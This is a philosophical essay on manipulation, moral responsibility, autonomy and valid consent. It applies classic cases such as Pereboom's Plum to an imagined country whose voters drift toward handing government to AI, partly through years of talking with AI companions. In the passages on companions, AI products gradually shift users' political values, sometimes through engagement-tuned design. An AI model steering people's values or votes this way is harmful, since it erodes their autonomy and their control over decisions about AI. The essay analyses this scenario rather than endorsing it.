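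- A manipulator is driving to his next victim when his truck hits a rumble strip. A coffee cup falls on the button of his machine, and the signal changes the values of a woman asleep on a passing bus.

De Marco and Cyr expect that anyone who excuses Sally for killing George will also excuse the killers in these stories. Each manipulator-focused view they examine has trouble with at least one of the stories, because it ties the excuse to what the manipulator intended, how skilled he was or how reliably he could get his way. Bypassing views can excuse all the killers, since in every version someone's values change drastically in a way that bypasses her judgment. De Marco and Cyr don't choose between the two kinds of view, because bypassing views still fail in Ernie's case and every existing view has some consequence that is hard to accept.

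The video platform's defence is that its engineers never aimed to change the nurse's mind about government. If Sally isn't responsible for killing Henry, that defence can't be enough to show that the nurse is as free as before. Sally's case doesn't show that the nurse is less free either, because the nurse watched the clips awake and could have argued with them.

### Professor Plum's four histories

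Derk Pereboom uses cases like these to argue for a much broader conclusion: people could not be free and responsible if determinism were true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature left only one possible future. Compatibilists believe they could be. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, describes Pereboom's four cases. In each, Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons, yet meets the main conditions that compatibilists have proposed for freedom. For example, he can respond to moral reasons, and he wants to act on the desires that move him.

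In the first case, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to guarantee the murder. In the second, neuroscientists created him and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. In the third, "the rigorous training practices of home and community" have made him that way. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum is plainly not responsible in the first case and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that could make him responsible in one and not in the other. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and that the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision in all four cases.

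The third case is the closest to cultural change. No one operates on Plum or programs him. He grows up selfish because the people around him are selfish and raise him to be like them. If we replace his selfishness with ease about AI rule, we get a young voter from the imaginary country. But parents and teachers train children on purpose, even if none of them wants a murder. The bus driver's companion isn't training him to accept AI government, so the driver's history lies between the third case and the fourth. Pereboom would say its exact place makes no difference.

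If Pereboom is right, however, the voters on all four routes are equally unfree, including those who listened to the arguments and changed their minds for good reasons. He thinks determinism would deprive everyone of the kind of responsibility that makes people deserve blame simply because they knowingly did wrong, so opponents of the handover cannot use his argument to object to drift in particular.

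Buckareff tries to block the argument at its first case. He claims that pressing the button makes the decision pass through the intentions of other agents who can guarantee the outcome, so Plum no longer performs an intentional action at all. If this is right, it separates someone directly controlled by neuroscientists from everybody else. It doesn't help with the third case, where nobody has that kind of control, or even with the covert campaign, which only gives voters false evidence and lets them draw conclusions.

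In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom replies to a different objection, raised by Eddy Nahmias. When we read the first case, we probably assume that the neuroscientists would have pressed harder if Plum had been more altruistic. Pereboom therefore limits their equipment to adding 15 units of selfishness, exactly enough to make Plum decide to kill White. If Plum had just had good news, such as a pay rise, it would have taken 16, and he would not have decided to kill White. Pereboom still judges him not responsible. If that is correct, Plum isn't made unfree by the manipulator's readiness to correct him, which is so important to Yaffe. Pereboom admits that he can't call compatibilists irrational if they don't share his intuitions.

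### A machine that nobody designed

Pereboom also claims that Plum would not be responsible if the neuroscientists' work had been done by a machine that came into being spontaneously, with no designer. Xiaofei Liu drew the opposite conclusion from a similar case, which De Marco (2022) describes in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*. Plum grows up amid radio signals sent out at random by a machine that nobody designed or controls. The signals shape his character, values and way of reasoning, but he thinks like an ordinary person. Liu argues that such a machine is just another natural cause. Since natural causes shape everyone in a deterministic world, Liu concludes that this Plum is as responsible as anybody else, and that removing the manipulator does make a difference.

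Liu then poses a dilemma for defenders of bypassing views. If they excuse Plum because the signals bypassed his capacities, they must excuse every ordinary person in a deterministic world and give up compatibilism. If they hold him responsible, they must also hold him responsible when a manipulator sends the identical signals, which most people find hard to accept.

De Marco answers that the story covers two very different machines. A strong one changes Plum's values so suddenly and radically that killing White, once unthinkable, becomes attractive. A weak one only prompts him, much as a friend's provoking remark might. Mele's view excuses a person if three conditions hold. First, for years his values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and he was responsible for having those values. Second, something very recently bypassed his capacities without his consent and suddenly and radically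 changed his values, so that the act now attracts him. Third, the change left him unable to do otherwise, or able to do so only because of the new values. Plum with the strong machine meets these conditions and ordinary people don't, so excusing him doesn't commit anyone to excusing everybody. With the weak machine, Plum is responsible, and it isn't hard to believe that he would also be responsible if a person had sent the signals.

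The nurse does not come close to meeting Mele's conditions. She was only mildly opposed to the handover, and it took months of clips to change her mind.

De Marco is also unsure whether Plum would lack responsibility if he received weak signals throughout his life. Even if the signals tended to bypass his capacities, they may be no different from marketing, product design or nudges. De Marco also thinks responsibility can come in degrees, so a moderate change that bypasses a person's judgment might reduce it without removing it. But he says our judgments become unreliable when a story covers so many influences over so long a time, and he stipulates that the weak signals never add up to a radical reversal. The harder case for succession is someone who once found AI rule unthinkable and comes to want it through many small changes, each easy to resist.

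### Why origins might not matter

Some philosophers accept that Sally is responsible. This is called a hard-line reply, and De Marco and Cyr (2024) survey the options in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Frankfurt takes the hardest line. He thinks that how freely and autonomously someone chooses depends on how his desires and choices fit together around the time he acts, not on where the conditions that led him to choose came from. On this view the psychologists, the storm, the feed, the companions and the open argument are all irrelevant, and a voter who wholeheartedly favours the handover is free, whatever her history.

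Michael McKenna runs Pereboom's argument backwards. He suggests starting with the ordinary Plum of the fourth case, about whom an open-minded person should be undecided. If no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters, she should also be undecided about the Plum whom neuroscientists manipulate by pressing a button. McKenna adds that our intuitions developed alongside ordinary practices and may be poor guides to such strange situations. In support, he cites some new parents and religious converts who report having changed radically without foreseeing or controlling it. These are real natural-force cases, and we don't usually excuse a new mother's actions just because she would have acted differently a year earlier.

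The comparison with parents is a good argument against the idea that every radical, unplanned change makes a person unfree. It is a weaker defence of the companions, because most parents chose to have a child and had heard that it would change them.

McKenna has also suggested that the victims of such operations are responsible for what they do but, unlike Chuck, not for the characters they act from. By analogy, the bus driver seems responsible for his vote but not for having become someone who would cast it.

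### How ordinary people judge manipulated agents

All these arguments rely on intuitions about cases, so it matters what people's intuitions are and which features of the cases produce them. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) ran seven experiments, each with 480 people recruited online in the United States. They gave each participant one version of one of six stories in which one cause makes another bring about a death.

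In one story used by Murray and Lombrozo, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a drugged pill into a cup of coffee. The drug makes a businessman desperately want to kill someone, and he deliberately knocks over a table, killing Cedric. In another version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman does the same thing because he would rather kill someone than be scalded. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far each character was morally responsible, acted of his own free will, deserved blame and caused the death. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings, then added one at a time the features that distinguish the tourist from the pigeon.

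The second person's rating did not differ significantly according to whether the first cause was a human being, acted intentionally or foresaw the immediate effects, but three other features lowered it. The table gives the average ratings across all six stories for a second person who meant to kill.

| What the first cause adds | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intends the second person's action | 5.83 | 5.47 |
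| Also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Bypasses the second person's reasoning, instead of changing his surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 |
| All the features together, compared with a cause like the pigeon | 5.74 | 3.52 |

Bypassing had by far the largest effect of any single feature. On the free will question alone, it lowered the average from 5.23 to 2.78. Murray and Lombrozo also found that the second person's intentions affected the first person's rating, even though the second person acts later and can't have influenced the first. So part of the apparent effect of manipulation may come from two people sharing an intention. Only bypassing lowered the victim's rating by significantly more than this reverse effect.

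This seems to favour bypassing views, but the experiments included no case like Natalie's, because someone intended the bypassing in every version that had it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a version in which the pigeon drops the drugged pill by accident. De Marco and Cyr make a similar criticism of the comparison between the tourist and the pigeon. The drug changes the businessman far more than the nut does, so the two versions differ in the size of the change as well as in whether there is a manipulator.

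The closest comparison to Natalie's case comes from an earlier study by Adam Feltz, which Murray and Lombrozo summarise. Participants held Plum significantly more responsible when a brain tumour made him act as he did than when a person manipulated him. So for at least some people, a manipulator matters beyond the change itself. Feltz also tested Pereboom's four cases and found significantly different ratings for each. Only the Plum whom someone manipulated directly was rated below the midpoint of the scale, so on average people didn't excuse the Plum whom culture had trained. In another study, by Phillips and Shaw, workers who attacked a village got less blame if their government had intentionally manipulated them into it than if it had influenced them unintentionally. De Marco and Cyr note that this difference was small and that the workers did not undergo a radical change like Sally's.

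Murray and Lombrozo excluded between 121 and 202 people from each experiment, mostly because they failed a comprehension question or seemed to have taken part already. The stories are about murder, mind-controlling drugs and subliminal signals. The ratings show how people judge strangers in such stories, but only further research could show how they judge a neighbour who, over five years, came to like the idea of AI government.

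Murray and Lombrozo explain their results by how firmly an outcome depends on each person's mind. If Romeo wants to reach Juliet and a wall is in the way, he goes around it, so his reaching her depends more on what he wants than on where the wall is. A manipulator who would adapt in this way makes the outcome depend less on the victim's own thinking, which is close to Yaffe's point about the captor. If people respond to this, they should excuse the voters in the covert campaign more readily than the bus driver. If the bus driver had thought differently, his vote would have changed, and no one would have tried to change it back.

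### From an overnight change to a five-year drift

Sally had no chance to examine her new values before they took hold. The bus driver had about 1,800 evenings to ask himself whether he was getting too fond of his companion's judgment. On a bypassing view this counts in favour of his freedom, because a slow change gives a person's capacities time to work. But a slow change also gives people hardly any reason to use that time to object. Nothing ever startled the driver the way Sally's new desire startled her.

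He also kept most of his values. He still loves his late wife, distrusts the council and would be horrified to hurt anyone, and he could weigh the handover against all of that. Sally's old values were gone, so she had nothing left to weigh killing against. Drift like this leaves a voter with far more to reason from than the famous cases do, unless the companions change his other values too.

Sally's friends would have seen at once that something was wrong with her. But if half the country changes its mind over the same five years, friends change together, and the people who might have pointed out the change no longer find it odd. The thought experiments change one person and keep everybody else the same, so they don't show whether a change is worse for a person's freedom when her neighbours share it.

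Over decades, some voters would also have grown up talking to AI companions from early childhood. They never held earlier values for the companions to replace, so they are more like Ernie and Bernie than like Sally. Ernie seems less free than Bernie only because Diana planned his life, and no one planned these voters' lives. On either family of views, it is hard to say why they are less free than people who grew up with television. Someone who thinks they are less free has to look at what the companions did to their ability to reflect, or else say that no upbringing leaves a person free.

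Finally, these cases all concern whether a person deserves blame for what she did, which is a different issue from whether her consent is valid. A fifteen-year-old who steals a car can deserve blame for it, but he can't sign a binding mortgage. Even if the hard-liners are right that drifted voters are fully responsible for voting yes, it doesn't follow that their votes make the handover permissible. John Martin Fischer thinks that what we notice in Sally is a loss of autonomy, and that people can be responsible without being autonomous. If he is right, her case may be more relevant to whether the voters' consent is valid than to whether the murderers are to blame.

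## What theories of autonomy say about attitudes that drifted

After five years of evening talks, the bus driver looks forward to a handover and would be disappointed if it were voted down. Even if he is fully responsible for his vote, the attitude behind it might not be his own.

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the final say on it. Her choice has nonalienation if it comes from her own deep commitments. A friend who hides a dieter's chocolate may promote his nonalienation by helping him keep his resolution, but she overrides his sovereignty by making the decision for him. The driver has sovereignty, at least until the handover, because nobody else cast his vote. But his vote may not have come from his own commitments, and philosophers disagree about how to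 find out whether it did.

### Whether he stands by it

In Harry Frankfurt's theory, people have desires about their desires, and a desire is a person's own when he wants to have it. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes he didn't, so the craving is in an important sense not his. The driver easily meets Frankfurt's condition, because he welcomes the handover, is glad that he welcomes it, and would be sorry to go back to his old suspicion of machines.

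Suppose, though, that the driver still bristles when software turns down a neighbour's pension, and is ashamed of this because he has come to see it as a prejudice. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses a similar case from Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. If higher-order desires determine which of her attitudes are her own, her obedience is hers and her reluctance is not. Friedman thinks the reverse may well be true. An upbringing can instil desires about desires as easily as any others, so the driver's shame may be a product of the last five years, and his irritation may come from the values he had before.

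Frankfurt's theory has even less basis for finding a loss of autonomy when a person has no such inner conflict. Enoch describes a woman in a community where wives commonly go hungry so that their husbands can eat more than they need. She starves herself, approves of doing so, and has no conflicting desire at any level. Frankfurt could reply that if nothing in her objects, there is no self left whose freedom anyone has taken. Enoch finds this answer depressing because it implies that oppression takes away none of a woman's autonomy once it has fully succeeded. He would accept it only if no better theory were available.

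In John Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, an attitude is autonomous only if the person could reflect on it, knowing how it came about, without feeling deeply alienated from it. Alienation means wanting to reject the attitude and be rid of it. His example is a devoted revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disown her politics on learning this, her autonomy is in question. But a person needn't approve of how an attitude came about for it to be autonomous. A man can think his parents were too strict and still accept how he turned out.

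A researcher might tell the driver that men like him who never had a companion still oppose the handover, and that he changed his mind because his companion was kind to him every evening. He might be shaken, but he might also say that his late wife changed his mind about plenty of things by being kind to him, and that he doesn't regret those changes either. In that case, the attitude is his by Christman's test. But he may answer differently if the researcher adds that the company tried out forty tones of voice and chose the one that kept people paying. The result of the test seems to depend on how much of the history he hears and who tells it.

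Sharma and colleagues report that some of the Claude users who regretted sending AI-drafted messages disowned them with phrases like "it wasn't me". Those users had a particular message to regret, while the driver has only a view that he holds a little more firmly each year.

Christman also requires that nothing distort the reflection so badly as to guarantee its result. He mentions drugs, intimidation, and schooling that severely limits people's chances to raise questions. The driver does most of his reflecting aloud with the companion, which may bias the result but hardly guarantees it, so he still meets this requirement. Christman himself worries about reflection. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude is plainly in love with his cousin Sue, but when he examines his feelings, his Christian upbringing leads him to decide that they are only friendly concern. This suggests that people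 who examine their own feelings may find what their surroundings have taught them to find.

### Preferences that adapt behind a person's back

Philosophers have a standard case of autonomy damaged without a manipulator. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fox to illustrate adaptive preferences, which people form unconsciously to fit the options they have. He contrasted this with character planning, in which someone knows her options are limited and deliberately trains herself to want what she can get. The fox thinks less of what he can't have, while a character planner typically learns to value what she can have. *Sour grapes and character planning* (Bovens 1992) adds that only the planner ends up with coherent preferences.

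Elster thought that character planning was compatible with autonomy and that the fox's adaptation was not, but he had trouble explaining why. Colburn points out that the fox's change being unconscious can't be the reason, because hunger and tiredness also arise without our choosing them. He proposes that the problem is covert influence, meaning an influence that could not explain the preference if the person knew about it. If a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, the audience will suppose they want ice cream because it is delicious. Once they learn about the frames, they must find another reason for wanting it or treat the desire as a nuisance. Likewise, the fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour while admitting that he believes it only because they are too high.

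Colburn's idea suggests asking whether the driver could keep his attitude if he knew what really explained it, which is a sharper test than asking whether he approves of it. Suppose he is willing to let an AI run the Treasury because it remembered his wife's name. Hardly anyone would accept that as a good reason, so if it is the real explanation, he can hold the view only while he believes he has a better one, and the influence is covert. But he may say that five years of daily dealings have shown him what these systems are like. He can know that this explains his view and still hold it, just as the woman who moved to the rainy country can learn that she merely got used to the rain and still not mind it.

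Researchers could tell a random half of a group of AI companion users how companions had shifted opinion, then see whether the shift shrank in that half. If it did, part of the influence had depended on people not knowing about it. If it didn't, the influence might still be objectionable, because Colburn claims that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, not that it is sufficient.

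It is less clear that welcoming the handover is an adaptive preference. Enoch asks us to imagine a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. When she finds that she lacks the talent for music, she chooses philosophy, but her preferences haven't changed. They become adaptive only if she persuades herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could write great music. Many voters may back the handover because they think AI will end up running everything and an orderly transfer is better than a chaotic one. Like the teenager when she first chooses philosophy, they are picking the best option they think they have. To find adaptive preferences, a pollster would have to ask supporters whether they would still want the handover if people could go on governing themselves as well as they do now, and some of the 60% would presumably say no.

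The driver would say yes, so his case needs a different diagnosis. Perhaps his preferences about company adapted earlier, as his friends died or moved away, and he gradually came to think he preferred the companion even to the friends he could no longer have. His warmth towards AI would then rest on a sour-grapes judgment about people, although his political views were never a response to a lack of options.

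Even so, it might not count against him. Breakey writes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few critics would say adaptive preferences carry no weight. Enoch defends them further, since it seems irrational to keep chasing the unattainable, and coming to like the best available option may help people survive oppression. Enoch grants that there is usually something wrong with the reasons for these preferences. If you offer me money to believe that the number of stars is even, you give me a reason to have the belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the pain of wanting friends is a reason to stop wanting them, but it doesn't make friendship less desirable. The driver's preference is therefore somewhat irrational, but Enoch thinks a preference can be irrational in this way and still be entirely one's own.

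He argues that injustice in a preference's history is what damages autonomy. The starving woman's preference is less than fully hers because a social order that violates her rights shaped it, even though nobody planned what she would want. The fox's autonomy is intact because he was just too short to reach the grapes. His autonomy would be damaged if the grapes were rightfully his and somebody had taken them away.

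The injustice also has to shape the preference in the right way. In one of Enoch's examples, a kidnapper holds someone for years in a room with a piano, and the victim comes to love the piano. The kidnapping was a grave wrong, but the love of music seems to be the victim's own. Suppose, as before, that the driver bought his companion because the council unjustly closed the day centre. His liking for it seems similar, because the injustice of the closure had little to do with the attitude he formed. If so, his attitude passes the test of injustice, whereas attitudes produced by a covert campaign fail it, because the lies that persuade the voters also wrong them. Enoch doesn't claim that passing this test is enough for autonomy. False beliefs and conflicts among a person's own desires can also undermine it.

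### Reasons, commitments and scores

*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff 2025, *Moral Philosophy and Politics*) sets out two conditions for an autonomous life and applies them to social media. A person must be able to act for good reasons, meaning facts that really count in favour of what she does. Her decisions must also cohere, often enough, with her wider commitments and plans. Both conditions are matters of degree. In the paper's example, Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French. Her feed shows her friends at parties, then an advert for concert tickets, and she buys two. She may have had a good reason to go to the concert. But if the feed keeps prompting her when she feels left out, she will have spent a year of evenings acting on reasons that have little to do with her plan to learn French.

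Graff is writing about feeds, and his definition of social media excludes services that only send messages to one person, but his conditions still apply to the driver. Whether the driver still responds to good reasons depends partly on skills he may have let lapse. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS has lost a skill but no control over her life, and that it is worse to lose a skill needed to perceive or judge things accurately. If the driver's companion has summed up every election leaflet for five years, he may be out of practice at telling an honest candidate from one who only sounds honest.

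The driver has more trouble with coherence. Suppose he was a union man for thirty years and argued that bus drivers should have a say in running the depot. Permanently giving AI systems the final say over everything is hard to reconcile with that. Graff allows that autonomous people change their commitments in response to experience, and he doesn't expect them to have a theory of why. But Alice has to either follow up her decision to learn French or knowingly drop it. The driver did neither. He never decided that having a say was less important than he had thought; the subject just stopped coming up. Among the faults his history has under these theories, this one seems the most typical of slow drift, because an abrupt change would have forced him to notice the conflict.

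The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes another way commitments can drift, which he calls value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and the simplified version takes over her reasoning. For example, she buys a fitness tracker for her health and ends up caring about her step count. The driver used to think that a good council was fair, listened to people and treated the old with respect. AI services publish waiting times and satisfaction scores, and after five years he thinks that good government means fixing problems quickly. By that standard he may be right to prefer AI. The scores aren't covert, so the change passes Colburn's test. On Nguyen's account, the driver still loses something, because he has adopted a ready-made standard when he could have worked out one that fitted his own life.

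None of this requires that anyone meant to change him. Graff compares a platform's influence on its users to exposing people to asbestos, which puts them at undue risk even if nobody can show that it gave any of them cancer. On this view, influencing people is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts their autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. A company that makes AI companions and had read good trial evidence of such a risk could no longer defend itself by saying it was only selling companionship.

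### Who is there to answer to

Relational theories of autonomy focus less on a person's own mind and more on her relations with other people. On Andrea Westlund's account, an autonomous person is ready to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. Marina Oshana holds that autonomy depends on a person's actual standing among others, including whether she has real options and whether someone else can overrule her.

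Suppose the driver has a sister who calls every Sunday and tells him he is a fool to trust the thing. He has to defend himself every week, and if he still favours the handover after five years, his view has held up under regular criticism. Without the sister, he may hold the same opinion, but nobody has ever made him defend it. His companion would listen to his reasons, but a product that people pay for because it is pleasant is unlikely to challenge him as she does. Diana Meyers, whom Graff draws on, counts the ability to stand by one's plans against opposition among the skills of autonomy, and a man whom nobody opposes gets little practice at this.

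Oshana's account also raises a problem with the handover itself, because AI systems could overrule everybody afterwards. Some theorists hold that no choice to sell oneself into slavery can be autonomous, whatever its history, and they might say the same of a permanent handover. If the handover cannot be autonomous either, the voters who listened to open argument are in the same position as the driver. Enoch resists judging a preference's autonomy by its content alone. He thinks somebody could autonomously hold any preference, however bad, in some conceivable circumstances.

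### When the change also shapes the judge

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a "reflexivity problem". People can notice that they have lost a job or that their vote no longer counts. But culture shapes the preferences they use to judge cultural change, so a successful change may feel to them like a change in what they want rather than a loss. Sahoo argues for this but offers no data. If he is right, the driver may endorse his attitude because the drift also changed the preferences he judges it by.

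The driver's endorsement would then be only weak evidence that his attitude is his own. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of people who made an attitude their own would endorse it on reflection, and so would 90% of people whose whole outlook had shifted without their noticing. If we began with a 50% credence that the driver's attitude was his own, learning that he endorses it should raise that credence only to about 51%. Frankfurt could reject the premise that endorsement is evidence of autonomy. On his theory autonomy consists in endorsement, so there is no hidden fact for the test to miss.

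Slowness makes the problem worse. Suppose the driver's attitude is scored from 0 to 10, and at any time he can accept a view up to two points from his own. He moves from 1 to 9 in five years, or 1.6 points a year. Each December he could accept the view he will hold the following December, yet at the start he would have been appalled by the man he became. We can't simply side with the earlier man, because the same rule would condemn someone who slowly lost a racial prejudice by working alongside the people he had despised.

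A theory of autonomy avoids the problem to the extent that its verdict depends on something the drift hasn't changed. Coherence is a real check only while the driver still believes in having a say at work. Under Christman's test, the driver considers how his attitudes changed, but he judges that history with the attitudes he has now. Colburn's test does better because it depends on whether the influence would survive exposure, not on whether the driver approves of it. But drift can affect that too. In a country where everyone thought kindness was a good qualification for government, the poster about the Treasury would embarrass nobody.

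Injustice and the presence of a sister are facts outside the driver's head, so changes in his attitudes have the least effect on tests that rely on them. The condition about good reasons is also protected if, as Derek Parfit thought, some things count for or against an action whatever anyone wants. It is less protected if, as Bernard Williams thought, a person's reasons depend on what she would want after deliberating rationally, since the driver would start deliberating from his changed attitudes. But people have to apply these tests, and a judge in the changed country may see no injustice in a product she loves. For this reason Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies to set rules for whole classes of cultural AI before companies release them. He concedes that an assembly might freely choose more AI influence and has no clean solution to that.

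His claim that people can't recognise cultural change is too strong as a general rule. Grandparents often complain about it, and in the imaginary country four in ten voters still oppose the handover and can say what has changed. The reflexivity problem is most serious when a change reaches nearly everyone.

### How AI-driven change differs from ordinary culture

An obvious objection is that all values come from unsteered culture. Nobody planned for the English to queue or to find eating dogs revolting. If an unplanned origin makes the driver's attitude alien to him, his love of dogs must be alien too. The objection succeeds against anyone who complains only that the change was unsteered. Enoch accepts that presumably none of our preferences are fully self-created, and Colburn says that independence was never meant to be freedom from all influence. A critic of AI-driven change therefore has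 to say what is different about it.

Sahoo thinks AI differs in kind from earlier technologies because they only amplified and shaped what people did, whereas AI can replace people even as partners in conversation. He also points to speed as a difference.

The speed of a change in attitudes has mixed effects on autonomy. If adults live for about 62 years after turning 18, newcomers replace roughly 8% of them in five years. Even if every newcomer favoured the handover and everyone who died had opposed it, support would rise only from 10% to 18%. So most of the change in the imaginary country must have happened in people who remember thinking otherwise. Rapid change gives them less time to examine their new attitude, but they can compare it with the one they remember, which people can't do when a value shifts over three generations.

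AI could let ideas spread without people to carry them, and that does look like a difference in kind from earlier cultural change. But the need for human hosts, which Kulveit and his co-authors describe as a limit on harmful ideas, protected communities from ruin much more than it protected their members' autonomy. A strict sect, for example, can last for centuries and leave its children very little room to question it.

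Variety matters more. Suppose that each source of influence leans for or against AI rule at random and independently, with a typical lean of $s$. The typical lean of the average over $n$ equally important sources is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a million fathers, the individual leans nearly cancel out, leaving a thousandth of $s$. With four AI models behind all the companions, half of $s$ remains. Real fathers are not independent, because they share newspapers and churches, so a country with one church and one broadcaster may have had less variety than one with four models. The difference is again one of degree, though it could be enormous. It determines whether the driver will ever meet someone whose companion has led them the other way.

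Chances to dissent depend on how a companion is designed as well as on numbers. A companion could put the case against the handover better than most neighbours, if its makers wanted it to or the driver asked. But it can't easily take the position of a neighbour, who will have to live under whatever government the two of them talk each other into. Sahoo may be right that something changes in kind when AI systems replace the people with whom someone works out his values. The driver has only partly replaced them and could still ring his sister, so for him the change is one of degree. Autonomy also comes in degrees, so even partial replacement can make his view less his own than it would have been. It also gives him fewer chances to influence other voters, since winning an argument with his sister might change her vote, but winning one with his companion changes nobody's.

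## When an unsteered change of attitude invalidates consent

Even if the bus driver's liking for AI rule is less his own than it might have been, his vote could still give somebody permission to go ahead, just as a man who marries mainly to please his mother is still married. Whether the driver's vote does so depends on what invalidates consent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives three conditions for valid consent to medical treatment: the patient must have the capacity to decide, have enough information, and agree voluntarily. Consent can therefore fail because of the patient's condition, such as delirium, or because of how her doctor got her to agree, such as by threatening her. Whether an agent caused the problem matters a great deal when the problem is pressure on the patient, but hardly at all when it is delirium.

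### Infection, threats and drink

A woman will die unless a surgeon removes her infected leg. She reluctantly signs the consent form, and her consent is valid even though the infection left her no decent alternative. Now suppose that her leg is healthy and the surgeon threatens to shoot her unless she signs. She again signs because she would rather lose a leg than die, but her signature does not give the surgeon permission to operate. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, treats both verdicts as widely shared. Pressure invalidates consent when it is coercion by the person who receives the consent, but not when it comes from natural misfortune.

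A man signs the same surgical consent form while too drunk to follow a sentence. The surgeon does not have his permission, whether he chose to drink, had his drink spiked, or has a rare gut disorder that turns food into alcohol. Wertheimer (2010), in *Intoxication*, asks whether a man may have sex with a woman who clearly agrees while voluntarily drunk, and treats this as a question about her competence. That question is hard when she is mildly drunk but not when she is severely drunk, and answering it doesn't require knowing what caused the drunkenness.

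Millum argues that threats can invalidate consent by controlling a person's decision. He cites Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, who hold that valid consent must be "substantially noncontrolled". A robber who says "Your money or your life!" takes over a decision that belongs to her victim. A robber who threatens only to mock him does not, because we can expect him to put up with mockery. Some powerful threats also leave consent valid. If a woman tells her idle boyfriend to pay rent or lose her, and he pays, the money is hers, because she has every right to leave him. So for Millum a threat invalidates consent when it is both controlling and illegitimate. An infection can be as hard to resist as a gun, but the patient still makes her own decision because nobody else has taken it over. Nobody has taken over the drunk man's decision either, but his consent is invalid because he is in no state to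 decide.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg was less sure that natural pressure is harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that having no decent alternative somewhat undermines voluntariness even when nobody has coerced anyone. *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a course handout, summarises his ranking of the ways to get people to act, from moving their bodies by force, through making the alternatives much worse, to threatening them. If voluntariness depends on how far a person's options shrink, an infection can undermine it as much as a gunman can.

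The encyclopedia gives a good reason not to go far in this direction. A rich woman who will die without an unpleasant drug has no decent alternative, yet nobody thinks her doctor wrongs her by prescribing it. After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, American military doctors could permissibly amputate the legs of consenting victims to save their lives. The entry argues that this was so whether the injuries came from nature, from contractors who had neglected safety rules or from long-standing American meddling in Haitian politics. *Exploitation, Criminalization, and Pecuniary Trade in the Organs of Living People* states the underlying view that desperate circumstances cannot wrongfully coerce or exploit anyone, because only "agents and agencies" have moral duties to breach.

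### A changed preference with working capacities

Nobody threatened the bus driver, and he can read a ballot paper as well as anyone, but what he wants has changed. Does the cause of that change affect whether his consent is valid, as the source of pressure does, or is it irrelevant, as the cause of drunkenness is?

The case for counting the driver's vote can start from the patient with the infected leg. Her consent counts even though circumstances that nobody arranged changed what she was willing to sign. The driver's attitude also changed through circumstances that nobody arranged, and he is better placed than she is, since he faces no threat of death and would be glad to get what he votes for. On Millum's explanation, coerced consent fails because someone without the authority makes the decision, and nobody has made the driver's decision for him. If drift voided consent, it would also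 void much else, including a convert's vows, a new mother's resignation from her job and the lease that the emigrant signed once she no longer minded the rain. It would also mean rejecting the driver's vote even though he understands the question as well as the official who rejects it.

An unsteered change of attitude can also invalidate consent. Suppose a tree's pollen made people want to lose a limb but left their memory and understanding untouched. A carpenter breathes it in, then asks a surgeon to remove his healthy left hand. He lists the risks correctly and says he can't wait. Hardly any surgeon would agree, even knowing that the pollen came from a tree and not from an enemy. His changed preference undermines his consent much as being drunk would. Consent protects people by making others wait until they are willing. If something can make them willing regardless of what they care about,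 that protection is gone, even though their minds still work well.

The carpenter's case shows that an accident can invalidate consent by changing only a preference. But his change was sudden, it threatens his livelihood, and it may wear off by Friday, so the surgeon loses nothing by waiting. If the pollen had worked over five years, and by the end he had changed his trade and discussed the matter with everyone he knew, we would be much less sure that he couldn't consent. The driver's case is more like this slower one.

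Some theories of competence would consider how badly a choice fits the chooser's life. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* describes a magician who asks a surgeon to amputate his hand. The magician works as a barista, still dreams of performing full time and hates accepting help. Because the operation clashes with these values, the doctors regard it as risky for him and set a high threshold of competence, which he fails to meet. By this standard, the driver's thirty years of arguing in the union for a say in running the depot would be a reason to test strictly whether he understands the handover.

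However, the test gets easier to pass as the drift goes further. If the companion's influence has also worn away his attachment to having a say, the handover no longer conflicts with anything he values, so the threshold falls. Likewise, a magician who had stopped caring about magic, independence and having two hands would face a lower threshold than one who had changed only a little. That seems right if he worked through the change himself, but not if the pollen caused it. So even this theory needs some account of how his values changed.

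### Mistakes that nobody induced

Many voters whose attitudes have drifted may hold false beliefs as well as new preferences. A lack of information can invalidate consent even if nobody lied, but it doesn't always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a patient can consent to a new drug whose side effects nobody yet knows. That patient can know that the risks are unknown and accept the uncertainty, whereas the patient in the first section read a misprinted leaflet that gave a hundredth of the real risk.

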